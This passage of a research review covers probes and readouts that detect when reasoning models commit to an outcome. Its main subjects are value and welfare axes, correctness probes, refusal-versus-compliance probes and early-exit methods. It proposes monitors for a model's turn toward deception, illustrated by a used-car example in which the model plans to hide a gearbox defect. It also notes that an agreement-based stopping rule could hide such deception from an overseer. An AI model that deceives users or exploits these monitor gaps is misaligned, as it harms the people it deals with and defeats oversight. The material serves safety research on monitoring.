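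|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

The model clearly needs these coordinates to solve mathematics problems, but it is less clear that this is because they carry an estimate of success. Xu and colleagues warn that a probe trained on different responses might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations. Zeroing such a coordinate could damage the model regardless of what information it holds. In layer 2, four controls aimed at large or influential components lowered accuracy to 65.8 percent at worst, well above the 37.0 percent for value neurons. Xu and colleagues did not run these controls in layer 5, where accuracy fell furthest.

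Removing the layer 2 neurons had little effect on accuracy on factual questions, which rose by 3.6 points on one benchmark and fell by 3.0 on another. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are specific to reward. But a mathematical solution may take hundreds of tokens and a factual answer may take only a few, so a small disturbance at each token has more chances to cause an error in mathematics.

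Other neurons track changes in value. To find them, Xu and colleagues used resampling to estimate the chance of a correct answer after each paragraph, then trained a probe to predict the TD error from the paragraph's activations. They call the most important coordinates "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. In their examples, one such neuron peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

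This kind of readout would suit a commitment monitor, since a jump in continuation probability is a large TD error. But the published test is easier than the monitor's task. Training and testing used only paragraphs in which the probability changed by more than 0.3, so the probe only had to rank large changes. A monitor must also distinguish them from the many paragraphs in which the probability changes little. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes averaged 0.28 over all layers, where 1 is a perfect match. The probe also standardises each activation by its average over the whole response, which a live monitor could only estimate from the text so far.

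The probe was still good enough to guide a search. Using it to choose among four candidates for each next step gave an average accuracy of 72.3 percent on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1 percent for choosing at random.

### The functional welfare axis

Training a model with rewards may reveal where it represents success. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained language models to move through a maze of emoji. One emoji brought a reward, another a punishment and a third neither. They chose emoji with little emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a card index, and got the same results when they swapped the rewarded and punished emoji. They then compared the models' hidden states before rewarded, punished and neutral moves.

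The vectors for reward and punishment pointed in nearly opposite directions. This would be true by definition if the researchers had only subtracted one group's average from the other's, so they included the neutral moves as well. In a discussion of *How's it going?* (2026), a summary of the work, Han adds that the result also holds when each group is compared with neutral moves alone.

Steering toward punishment made the models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, express uncertainty and refuse requests. Steering toward reward had the opposite effects. The same vectors worked in models that had not been trained on the maze, including one trained only to predict text. The researchers therefore argue that the maze training used a direction the models already had, which they call a functional welfare axis. It represents how well things are going relative to the model's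 goals, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

According to the summary, correct answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions also score higher on the axis than incorrect ones, even among answers given with similar confidence. At the time of the discussion, Han did not yet know whether the axis follows the total reward of a whole run, as a value function should. Because the axis is also linked to refusal, a fall along it during a harmful request could come from a failing attempt or from a model that is about to refuse.

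### Probes for correct answers

Two studies from 2025 trained probes directly on whether answers were correct. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) used a model's hidden states to predict whether it would solve a math problem. Half of the test answers were correct, so guessing would score 50 percent. Across two models and three sets of problems, the probe was right 60 to 76.4 percent of the time before the model had written any tokens. The table shows how the probe's accuracy changed for Llama-3.1-8B as more of the response became available. BERT is an older language model that received only the text.

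| Problems | BERT, before the response | Probe, before the response | Probe, halfway | Probe, full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |

On two of the three sets, the probe learned almost nothing from the response, so its success there must come mostly from the prompt, for example from signs of how hard the problem is. The study could not test this directly because each model gave one fixed response per problem, with no other attempts to compare.

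In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the answers a model reaches partway through its reasoning. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had another model judge whether the answer in each part was correct. They then trained a probe to predict that judgment from the hidden state at the end of the part. The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 for most models and datasets and above 0.9 for the best. In 21 of 24 cases, its predicted probabilities were off by 0.10 or less on average.

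The probe also worked before the answer appeared. For one 8-billion-parameter model, its accuracy rose from about 65 percent a tenth of the way through a part to 69 percent halfway and 79 percent at the end. But the probe predicts whether the next answer is correct, while a value predicts the final outcome. If the model is about to state a wrong answer that it will later correct, the probe's output should be low and the value high.

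A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to hard competition mathematics well, with an AUROC of 0.81, about the same as a probe trained on those mathematics problems. But its probabilities were off by 0.31 on average, compared with 0.10 for the other probe, so an alarm set at a fixed probability would have gone off at the wrong times. A probe trained on school mathematics ranked answers to logic puzzles poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.56.

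### One signal or several

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the correctness signals in these two studies could be part of a more general value direction. Steering along either the value axis or the functional welfare axis changes how often a model backtracks and its stated confidence, which gives the idea some support.

Other results point to several related signals. The value axis tracks stated confidence, whereas the functional welfare axis separates right from wrong answers at the same level of confidence. The boundary axis came from the same games as the value axis but responds to words in the user's message. Xu and colleagues got their largest effects in layers 2 to 5, while the value axis changes direction sharply after layer 13 and takes its useful form only later. (The two studies used different models, so the layers may not correspond.)

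No published study appears to have compared all of these signals in one model, though the experiment would require few resources. The hidden states of Qwen3-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between the value and welfare axes would be far larger, but one direction would still account for only 9 percent of the other's squared length. Hidden states are not spread evenly in all directions, so unrelated axes built by the same averaging method would be a fairer baseline than random directions. The readouts should also agree with each other across different attempts at the same problem. If they agree only across different problems, they may have nothing in common except that they track difficulty.

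### The missing test on deceptive traces

None of these studies measured its signal while a model was turning toward deception. Merrill and Srivastava's corpus already has the data for such a test, because it includes the probability of deception along each trace, estimated by resampling. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would be a good model to start with because more than half of its deceptive traces contain a jump in that probability.

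An axis from Qwen3-8B would not fit this model's hidden states, so researchers would need to build a new one. That takes a single pass through each of the 300 games, perhaps after rewriting them in this model's style. Researchers should use held-out games to choose the layer, and repeat the mathematics test, before looking at any deceptive trace. Otherwise they could pick a layer that matches the jumps only by chance, since there are dozens to try.

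The researchers would then average the value along the axis over each sentence and record the change from the previous sentence. They would compare the jump sentences with sentences at similar positions in traces from the same prompt. Since the value falls around words like "Wait", the comparison sentences should contain such words as often as the jump sentences do.

The test needs jumps toward honesty as well as toward deception, because each explanation of the axis predicts a different pattern:

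| What the axis tracks | Jump toward deception | Jump toward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in whatever course the model has settled on | Rises | Rises |
| Expected reward, when deception pays | Rises | Falls |
| Expected reward, when honesty pays | Falls | Rises |
| Nothing related to the decision | No consistent change | No consistent change |

In the used-car example, sentence 4 ("If I leave out the gearbox, he will probably buy today") gives the model a plan that seems likely to work. Under Jiang and colleagues' interpretation, the axis should show a rise there, but it should show the same rise if the model decides to tell the buyer about the gearbox and offer a discount. If that interpretation is right, the axis could show when the model committed to a plan, but identifying the plan would require a separate readout.

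Several of the existing settings give the model a reason to deceive. To separate confidence from expected reward, researchers would also need versions that reward honesty, such as one where a seller earns a bonus only if the buyer keeps the car for a year. Because new prompts change the probabilities, the researchers would have to resample for these versions. About 200 traces, with one matched comparison each, should be enough to detect a small average difference (a Cohen's d of 0.2). At 725 continuations per trace, as in the original study, this would require 145,000 continuations.

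A rise along the axis several sentences before the jump could serve as a warning, but one that comes only when the model writes "I will tell him the car runs perfectly" would add little to what a reader could already see in the text. Comparing the axis with a position-based rule and with random directions would show how much of any match comes from chance.

Jiang and colleagues leave open whether training a model to misbehave makes it assign a higher value to misbehaviour. Researchers could test this by adapting the word experiment. They would train some copies of a model to prefer hiding defects and others to prefer something harmless, such as recommending blue cars, then compare the same deceptive sentences' values on the axis before and after training. If the values rose only in the first group, that would be good evidence that the training had changed the value of deception. If they didn't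 change, the result would be hard to interpret, because the copies in the word experiment chose their trained word 88 percent of the time even though it had the highest value in only 36.2 percent of trials.

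## Probing for refusal and compliance

Researchers can also train a probe directly on the outcome they care about. Refusal is a common choice because harmful requests are easy to collect and a judge can usually tell whether a response is a refusal. Six recent studies used probes or related methods to find when a model settles on refusing or complying. The points they found range from before the first word of reasoning to the last few tokens before the response.

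### Building an outcome probe

An outcome probe is a linear probe that takes its labels from finished responses. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, and Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, follow much the same steps:

1. Give the model a set of requests and save its reasoning and final responses.
2. Label each final response as a refusal or as compliance, ignoring what the reasoning says.
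3. Choose a layer and a token position, and record the hidden state there.
4. Compress each hidden state to a few dozen numbers.
5. Fit a classifier that turns these numbers into a probability of refusal.
6. Test it on prompts that were not in the training data.
7. Apply it at successive positions along each trace.

Step 4 reduces the risk of overfitting. A hidden state of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many weights can fit almost any labels for 300 prompts, even random ones. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the training examples vary most, and the classifier receives only each state's position along those directions. Chan and colleagues kept 50 directions, and Ri and colleagues kept 100.

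The classifier in step 5 is a logistic regression:

P(refusal) = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here z is the compressed hidden state, w holds the learned weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability, so a sum of 0.8 becomes 0.69.

Step 6 matters most when each trace yields many examples. In one setting, Chan and colleagues cut the traces from 313 prompts after every sentence, which gave 10,263 examples. Neighbouring examples share nearly all their text and usually have the same label, so a random split would put near-copies of the test examples into the training data. Keeping all examples from one prompt on the same side of the split prevents this.

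For step 7, researchers can train a separate probe for each position or use a single probe at every position. A single probe takes less work, but its output may change only because the hidden states represent refusal differently from one position to another.

A probe learns the continuation probability if its labels come from responses that follow the complete reasoning, and the forced-exit probability if they come from responses given after the reasoning is cut short. After sentence 3 of the used-car example, a perfect deception probe would output 0.25 if trained on the first kind of label and 0.10 if trained on the second.

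### Comparing probes with text monitors

Chan and colleagues asked whether hidden states predict a model's response better than its reasoning text does. Their main model was s1.1-7B, which was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of scientific and mathematical reasoning. Such training tends to weaken refusals. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers made the model stop reasoning and respond (a forced exit), then labelled the response as safe or unsafe.

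They scored each monitor by F1, which combines precision (the share of responses it calls safe that are safe) and recall (the share of safe responses it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A monitor with a precision of 60 percent and a recall of 80 percent has an F1 score of 68.6 percent. The table gives the results on three sets of harmful requests.

| Monitor | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
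|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the true rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the text | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier, reading the text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

About 27 percent of the StrongREJECT responses were safe. A classifier that labeled every response safe would therefore score about 43. This is a stronger baseline than random guessing, and ModernBERT roughly matched it. The probe scores well above this. The text can be misleading because the model sometimes writes that a request is illegal and that it should not answer, then answers anyway.

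People had the same difficulty. Seven computer science graduate students read 60 traces and predicted the responses. Students who had first seen 100 labelled examples scored 52, and the others scored 57. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, scored higher than either group.

The probe's advantage is less clear for other models. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it had the best F1, at 58.0. But its area under the precision–recall curve, which covers every threshold, was 54.2, compared with 61.1 for a text classifier. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe and the text classifier were about equal on this measure. Part of the probe's lead in F1 may therefore come from a better choice of threshold.

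To test early prediction, Chan and colleagues gave the probe the first k sentences of the reasoning and had it predict the response the model would give m sentences later. The label still comes from stopping the reasoning, but only after the model has written those m sentences. As the stopping point moves toward the end of the trace, the target changes from the current forced-exit probability to the continuation probability.

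After 30 to 40 sentences, probes predicted the response 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. After five or fewer, their F1 for distant responses was 35 to 40. If about 27 percent of responses were again safe, calling every response safe would do at least as well.

Probes trained on immediate responses predicted distant responses better than probes trained at that distance. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model largely settles the outcome early. The amount of training data may also have contributed, because each combination of k and m provides only one example per prompt.

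When the researchers applied these probes to more of the reasoning, F1 rose almost linearly, from 50 with none to between 75 and 80 with all of it. They estimate that reliable prediction requires about half the reasoning. For the R1-Distill models, however, F1 levelled off.

### Reading the outcome at the first token

Ri and colleagues could predict the outcome much earlier. They studied Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, and labelled the responses these models gave after reasoning normally. Their prompts were 2,500 harmful requests, most disguised to get past safety training, and up to 6,750 harmless requests that look suspicious.

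The probe's input was the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning. Within each set of prompts, it separated refusals from compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliance, was 76 to 88 percent. A classifier given only the first token's text had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 on the combined prompts.

The model has written only one token at this point, so nearly all the information must come from the prompt. Probes at earlier positions support this, since the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at its end. The result shows that a model is much more likely to refuse some prompts than others and that its hidden state reflects the difference. Like any AUROC across prompts, the result does not show whether the reasoning can still change the response to a given prompt.

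Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 prompts, always complies with another 45, and is equally likely to do either on the other ten. Sampling one response per prompt gives about 50 refusals and 50 compliant responses, or 2,500 pairs of one refusal and one compliant response. A probe that predicts only each prompt's probability of refusal ranks every pair correctly except for 25 ties, in which both responses come from the last ten prompts. Its AUROC would be 0.995, even though the outcome on one prompt in ten depends entirely on the reasoning.

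Ri and colleagues also measured the distance between the average hidden states of refusing and complying traces, relative to the spread within each group. This separation was large at the first token, small through the middle of the reasoning and large again at the end. The dip may reflect variation unrelated to refusal rather than indecision in the model, because most traces begin alike but their tokens have little in common by the middle.

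*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also predicted harmful responses from the hidden states just after the first generated token. Its detector selects the most informative coordinates at each layer, averages those that behave alike and passes the result to a small neural network. Three language models judged each complete response, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. This removes borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to predict.

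For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the detector's F1 ranged from 63.7 to 79.3 on five sets of prompts. On one of them, HarmEval, it scored 78.5, compared with 69.3 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that read the prompt and the first ten tokens of the response. The detector was more accurate after the first token of the response than at the end of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds without separate reasoning, so its first token may already be the start of an apology.

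The Qwen3-8B results are harder to interpret because harmful responses were rare. The F1 of 83.1 on HarmEval is consistent with a test set of 94 responses in which only one was harmful, and the detector caught it but also raised one false alarm. The CatQA scores are consistent with three harmful responses, of which the detector caught one. Detectors also performed worse on prompt sets they weren't trained on. When trained on one set and tested on the other four, they had an average F1 of 42 to 59 for Llama and 59 to 72 for Qwen.

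### Stopping the reasoning early

Ri and colleagues also argue that reasoning rarely changes the outcome after its first fifth. Their evidence comes from forced exits, which cut the reasoning off and make the model respond immediately. They sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length, and generated eight responses from each cut. If a share q of these responses refuse, the score for that cut is 4q(1 − q). The score is 0 when all eight refuse or all eight comply, and it averages 0.875 when each response has an even chance of refusing.

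The average score was already below 0.2 at the 20 percent cut, so a model made to respond there usually gave the same kind of response every time. But the score does not compare one cut with another. If all eight responses complied at 20 percent and all eight refused at 100 percent, both cuts would score 0, although the outcome had reversed. The average could also be low even if some cuts were unsettled. If one cut in five were a coin toss and the others were fully settled, the average would be 0.175.

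A stronger test would compare q at different cuts of the same trace, or let the model continue reasoning from the 20 percent cut. The researchers did find that, on average, three of the models complied more as they reasoned longer, while gpt-oss-20b refused more.

The researchers also used forced exits to study wavering. Three language models labelled each sentence in traces from 500 prompts as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral. Between 15 and 34 percent of traces switched from one leaning to the other at least once. For each switch, the researchers generated 100 immediate responses from before it and 100 from after it. In about 74 percent of cases, the outcome was already "locked" before the switch, meaning that at most 5 percent or at least 95 percent of the responses refused.

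Under this rule, the used-car trace would count as locked after sentences 1 and 2, where the forced-exit probability of deception is 0.05. But about a fifth of free continuations from there end in deception, so further reasoning can still change a "locked" outcome.

Depending on the model, 71 to 92 percent of switches had no statistically significant effect on the immediate responses. Of the rest, 87 to 98 percent moved the responses in the direction the text suggested. Wavering in the text is therefore a poor sign that the model is still undecided, though it sometimes reflects real indecision.

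Ri and colleagues also ran an experiment that included the full reasoning. They sampled 32 responses per prompt with reasoning switched off and 32 with it on, which compares a forced exit before any reasoning with free continuation from the same prompt. The more common outcome, refusal or compliance, changed for 3 to 30 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Reasoning made gpt-oss-20b refuse more and the other three models comply more, on harmful and harmless requests alike. It did not make the models better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

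### Letting the reasoning continue

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) measured the continuation probability more directly. They sampled five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five responses to each trace. An automated judge scored each response from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In all four models they tested, the scores varied much less among responses to the same trace than among all responses to the same prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a trace was only 0.003.

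By the end of the reasoning, then, the response is nearly certain. To find out when it becomes so, the researchers took two of the models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and resampled the rest of the reasoning and the response ten times at each successive sentence.

The researchers chose only prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall and at most 0.03 within a trace. With five traces per prompt, this in effect means that two traces led to one outcome and three to the other. The selection guarantees that the reasoning, not the prompt, settles the outcome. They then drew 32 of the qualifying prompts at random for each model.

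In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation fell sharply near the start, often after the first sentence. The researchers then fixed the first sentence and sampled 15 continuations. For a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the opening was "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 when the opening described someone else asking the question.

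The same openings scored 1.00 and 0.13 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the same larger model. Point of view alone does not explain the pattern, because another opening that began "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" scored only 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.58 in the Qwen model.

In gpt-oss-20b, the average variation decreased gradually. The individual traces that the paper shows also changed gradually, which matters because an average could hide sudden changes at different points in different traces. The curves for individual traces are noisy, however, because they use ten continuations per sentence.

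Gpt-oss-20b learned to reason about safety rules before responding, whereas the R1-Distill models only imitated another model's reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may produce reasoning that looks like deliberation but doesn't function as it. The models also differ in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training. The researchers also found that changing the models' internal activity could weaken refusals, but it worked less reliably than in models without reasoning and somewhat reduced general ability.

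A model that commits early to refusing or complying may commit later to other behaviours. In Merrill and Srivastava's deception experiments, which also used free continuations, jumps toward deception in R1-Distill-Llama-8B came on average 58 percent of the way through the reasoning. A model may recognise a harmful request at once, but it often has to work out whether deception would help before deceiving someone.

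### Refusal signals that fall at the start or the end

Two other studies tracked a refusal signal token by token and found sudden drops at opposite ends of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe on the final token of each of 256 examples. Some were refusals of harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, and the rest were normal responses to ordinary conversations from UltraChat. The study then applied the probe to every token of new reasoning traces.

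In models with weak safety training, the probe's output rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the tokens that close the reasoning. In models with stronger safety training, it dropped little or not at all. Yin and colleagues conclude that models with weak safety training recognise harmful requests and intend to refuse, but suppress this intention just before responding.

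The probe may simply be detecting harmful subject matter. Every refusal in its training data followed a harmful request, and every normal response followed an ordinary one, so a probe that detected only the subject could also reach over 95 percent accuracy. Its output may be high during the reasoning because the hidden state represents a harmful subject, and may drop where the hidden state starts representing the response instead. Ri and colleagues' probe avoids this problem because its training data included both refusals and compliance for harmful requests, and both for harmless ones.

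Yin and colleagues also found that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. The increase in refusals is better evidence that the reasoning moves these models toward compliance, because it concerns their responses, but it does not show that the change happens in the last few tokens.

They also used the size of the drop to choose training examples. Fine-tuning R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the 700 examples with the largest drops reduced harmful responses on one benchmark from 32 to 5 percent. Training on the full set of 40,000 reduced them to 2.5 percent. The published comparison doesn't include training on 700 randomly chosen examples, so selecting examples by the size of the drop may have contributed little.

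In the other study, *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three R1-Distill reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They extracted refusal directions from each chat model and measured how strongly the hidden states of both models in the pair pointed along them. On 100 harmful requests per pair, this refusal signal dropped at the reasoning model's first generated token but stayed high in the chat model. The gap between the two widened by 189 percent of the average signal strength for the Llama pair, 100 percent for the larger Qwen pair and 20 percent for the smaller one.

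This signal may partly reflect the next word. Yang and colleagues extracted the directions by looking for components that affect whether the chat model starts its response with "Sure" or with "I", as in "I'm sorry". The R1-Distill models nearly always open with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refuse. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's signal also dropped on harmless requests. Probes that predict answers can also reflect the next word.

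The opening of a response does affect whether a model complies with a harmful request. Forcing the word "Safety" as the first token lowered harmful compliance from 37.4 to 4.5 percent in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49.2 to 20.1 percent in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. But the models would hardly ever choose this word themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether they normally decide to comply or refuse at that point.

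A correct probability of refusal has no predictable trend, so it cannot fall on average at a position known in advance, such as the first token or the end of the reasoning. Also, once the model has begun the closing marker, the marker's remaining tokens are certain to appear, so they cannot change the chance of refusal. Both drops must therefore come at least partly from what the readouts measure, unless the researchers averaged only over traces that ended in compliance.

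### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out what each study measured and where its results place the decision.

| Study | What it measured | Prompts | Where the decision appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Probe trained on forced exits | Harmful requests from three benchmarks | Gradually, with reliable prediction after about half the reasoning |
| Ri and colleagues, probe | Probe trained on normal responses | Difficult harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious | Before the reasoning |
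| Ri and colleagues, cuts | Agreement among forced exits | The same two kinds of request | Within the first 20 percent |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Free continuations | 32 prompts per model on which different traces led to different outcomes | Often the first sentence in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gradually in gpt-oss-20b |
| Yin and colleagues | Probe trained on refused harmful requests and ordinary conversations | Harmful requests | The last tokens before the response |
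| Yang and colleagues | Strength along a chat model's refusal directions | 100 harmful requests per pair of models | The first token |
| Wang and colleagues, *ForeSight* | Classifier trained on normal responses | Five benchmarks, without disputed responses | Just after the first token |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. Gpt-oss-20b is the clearest case. Ri and colleagues could read its outcomes at the first token, while Yamaguchi and colleagues found that they settled gradually. Both findings can be right because the first study included many prompts that the model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers, and the second excluded them. In the example of 100 prompts, the first method would give an AUROC of 0.995, while the second would select only the ten prompts whose outcomes were not settled in advance.

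The choice of prompts also affects which models seem safe. Yin and colleagues list Qwen3 reasoning models among those with stronger safety training. In Ri and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B complied with 12 percent of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench but 86 percent of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak. A study of where "well-aligned" models decide could therefore reach a different conclusion with different requests.

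Other differences arise because the studies measure different quantities. Forced exits can give consistent results long before the continuation probability settles, so one study's figure of the first 20 percent is compatible with the gradual change in gpt-oss-20b. Even the two outcome probes are hard to compare directly because the studies report different metrics. If the scores of Chan and colleagues' probe follow bell curves of equal width for safe and unsafe responses, and 27 percent of responses are safe, an F1 of 50 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70. Under these assumptions, their probe did worse before any reasoning than Ri and colleagues' probe did at the first token. But Chan and colleagues trained their probe on states from later in the reasoning, while Ri and colleagues trained theirs on the position where they tested it.

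Training probably also affects how early a probe can predict the outcome, though the evidence is indirect. Ri and colleagues found that safety methods that fine-tune a model on other models' reasoning lowered the first-token probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average, while methods that used the model's own reasoning left it about the same. An overseer would therefore need to test the probe again after developers retrain the model.

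The two studies that found sudden drops still conflict. Both tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on harmful requests, but one found a strong refusal signal that lasted through the reasoning, while the other found a signal that collapsed at the first token. The two signals cannot both measure an intention to refuse. For the Llama model, the resampling results favour an early decision, at least on prompts where the reasoning determines the outcome.

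The prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected would also make a good test for probes, because different traces from the same prompt led to different outcomes. If a probe tracks commitment, its AUROC within a prompt should start at 0.5 and rise in step with the resampled probabilities. The rise should come after the first sentence in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and be slower in gpt-oss-20b. None of the probe studies reports a comparison within prompts. Such a comparison would require labelled traces from more than 32 prompts, because researchers would have to train the probe on some prompts and test it on others.

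## Predicting the answer before the reasoning ends

Early-exit studies predict a model's answer while it is still reasoning. Most aim to save computation, since a model could stop reasoning once its answer no longer changes. These studies track the answer sentence by sentence or token by token, so they can suggest when a model commits to it. However, nearly all of them measure what the model would answer if it had to stop reasoning at that point, which can miss a later change in the answer.

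### How early exit works

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a procedure that most methods share:

1. Pause at a checkpoint in the reasoning.
2. Estimate whether the model has reasoned enough, for example from its confidence or from trial answers.
3. If it has not, let it continue to the next checkpoint.
4. If it has, add the marker that ends the reasoning and let the model write its answer.

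The trial answers in step 2 are forced exits. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes some rules that stop the reasoning once several trial answers agree, and others that use a jump in an answer's probability or probes on hidden states. The correctness probes and forced-exit safety probes in earlier sections could also be used to decide when to stop.

*Reasoning Theater* used a probe to decide when to stop DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. This cut the number of tokens by up to 80 percent on general-knowledge questions and 30 percent on difficult science questions, with similar accuracy. The probe could identify the final answer long before a monitor that read only the text, especially on the easier questions.

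Stopping early also removes reasoning that might have changed the answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined rules that stop the reasoning when trial answers agree. At a setting that saved 32 percent of tokens, one stop in nine ended the reasoning on an answer that the model abandoned when allowed to continue. In 155 of these 216 stops, the model would have corrected a wrong answer, and in 16 it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the other 45, both answers must have been wrong. A rule based on the model's confidence did better, losing as little as 0.3 percentage points of accuracy while saving 28 percent of tokens.

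An agreement rule could hide deception from an overseer who is looking for it. In the used-car example, the forced-exit probability of a lie is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.05 after the second and 0.10 after the third. Three forced replies, one after each sentence, would all be honest about 81 percent of the time, so a rule that requires three matching replies would usually stop there and record the model as honest. Yet 25 of every 100 free continuations from that point end in a lie.

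### Finding the commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues measured each sentence's importance by how much it raised the model's confidence in its forced answer. The largest rise marked the commitment boundary. They defined confidence as the probability of the answer's first token, so they discarded traces in which different answers began with the same token.

They also sorted sentences into three stages, using a threshold halfway between the model's confidence without reasoning and its confidence after all its reasoning. For example, values of 0.10 and 0.90 give a threshold of 0.50. Below the threshold, the model has no guess. Above it, the model has a final guess if the guess matches its eventual answer, and a mid-guess if it doesn't. In gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces, the average confidence in a mid-guess was 0.69, so a monitor that treated high forced-exit confidence as commitment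 would sometimes report an answer that the model later dropped.

The boundary came 13 to 23 percent of the way through the reasoning in Google's gemma-4-26B and 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. Its position depended more on the model than on the task. Words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, which fits Ri and colleagues' results on wavering before a refusal.

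Scalena and colleagues tested whether later text still matters. They changed numbers by up to five in gpt-oss-20b's competition mathematics traces, then forced the model to give a new answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, numbers altered before the boundary | Same answer, numbers altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the two conditions were not equal. The model could still read the intact text before the boundary when the researchers altered later numbers, but it saw only the altered text when they altered earlier ones. Some of the earlier numbers may also have been the answer itself. Altering half of the numbers in the later text still changed the answer in 28 percent of runs.

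### Detecting the boundary with a probe

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to predict the three stages from hidden states. The probe uses the last token of each recent sentence and no later text, so it can run while the model writes. It signals commitment after two final-guess predictions in a row. The table gives the probe's results on mathematics problems similar to its training data, with the delay as a share of the whole trace.

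| Model | Signal before the boundary | No signal | Signal exactly at the boundary | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| gemma-4-26B | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |

The study also reports detection rates of 92 percent for gpt-oss-20b and 98 percent for Qwen3-14B. For each model, the detections, early signals and misses add up to about 100 percent, so almost any signal after the boundary, however late, seems to count as a detection. In a trace of 60 sentences, the median delay for Qwen3-14B would be about 11 sentences. That may be early enough to stop a harmful reply, but it is too late to identify the sentence at which the model committed.

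Stopping with the probe preserved more accuracy than cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length, so the probe uses information beyond position. Many readouts have not been tested this way. On the mathematics problems, stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first final-guess prediction saved 39 percent of tokens and kept 89 percent of its full accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26 percent and kept 98 percent. On logic puzzles, however, stopping early saved only 6 percent of tokens and lowered accuracy from 97 to 86 percent.

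Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase they use to elicit an answer may make the model commit to one when it would otherwise have kept reasoning. The probe was trained on labels from these forced answers, so it has the same limitation.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that models often keep writing after their answer seems settled. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, they applied a model's own vocabulary layer to its hidden state at each step of reasoning to get the probability of the correct answer's token. They counted the model as committed when this probability exceeded 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated the correct answer by that step. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on an average of 61.9 percent of steps.

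Of 168,302 recorded mismatches, 58.0 percent came at steps where the readout barely changed. Li and colleagues interpret these steps as text the model writes after settling on its answer. In support, cutting the reasoning at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

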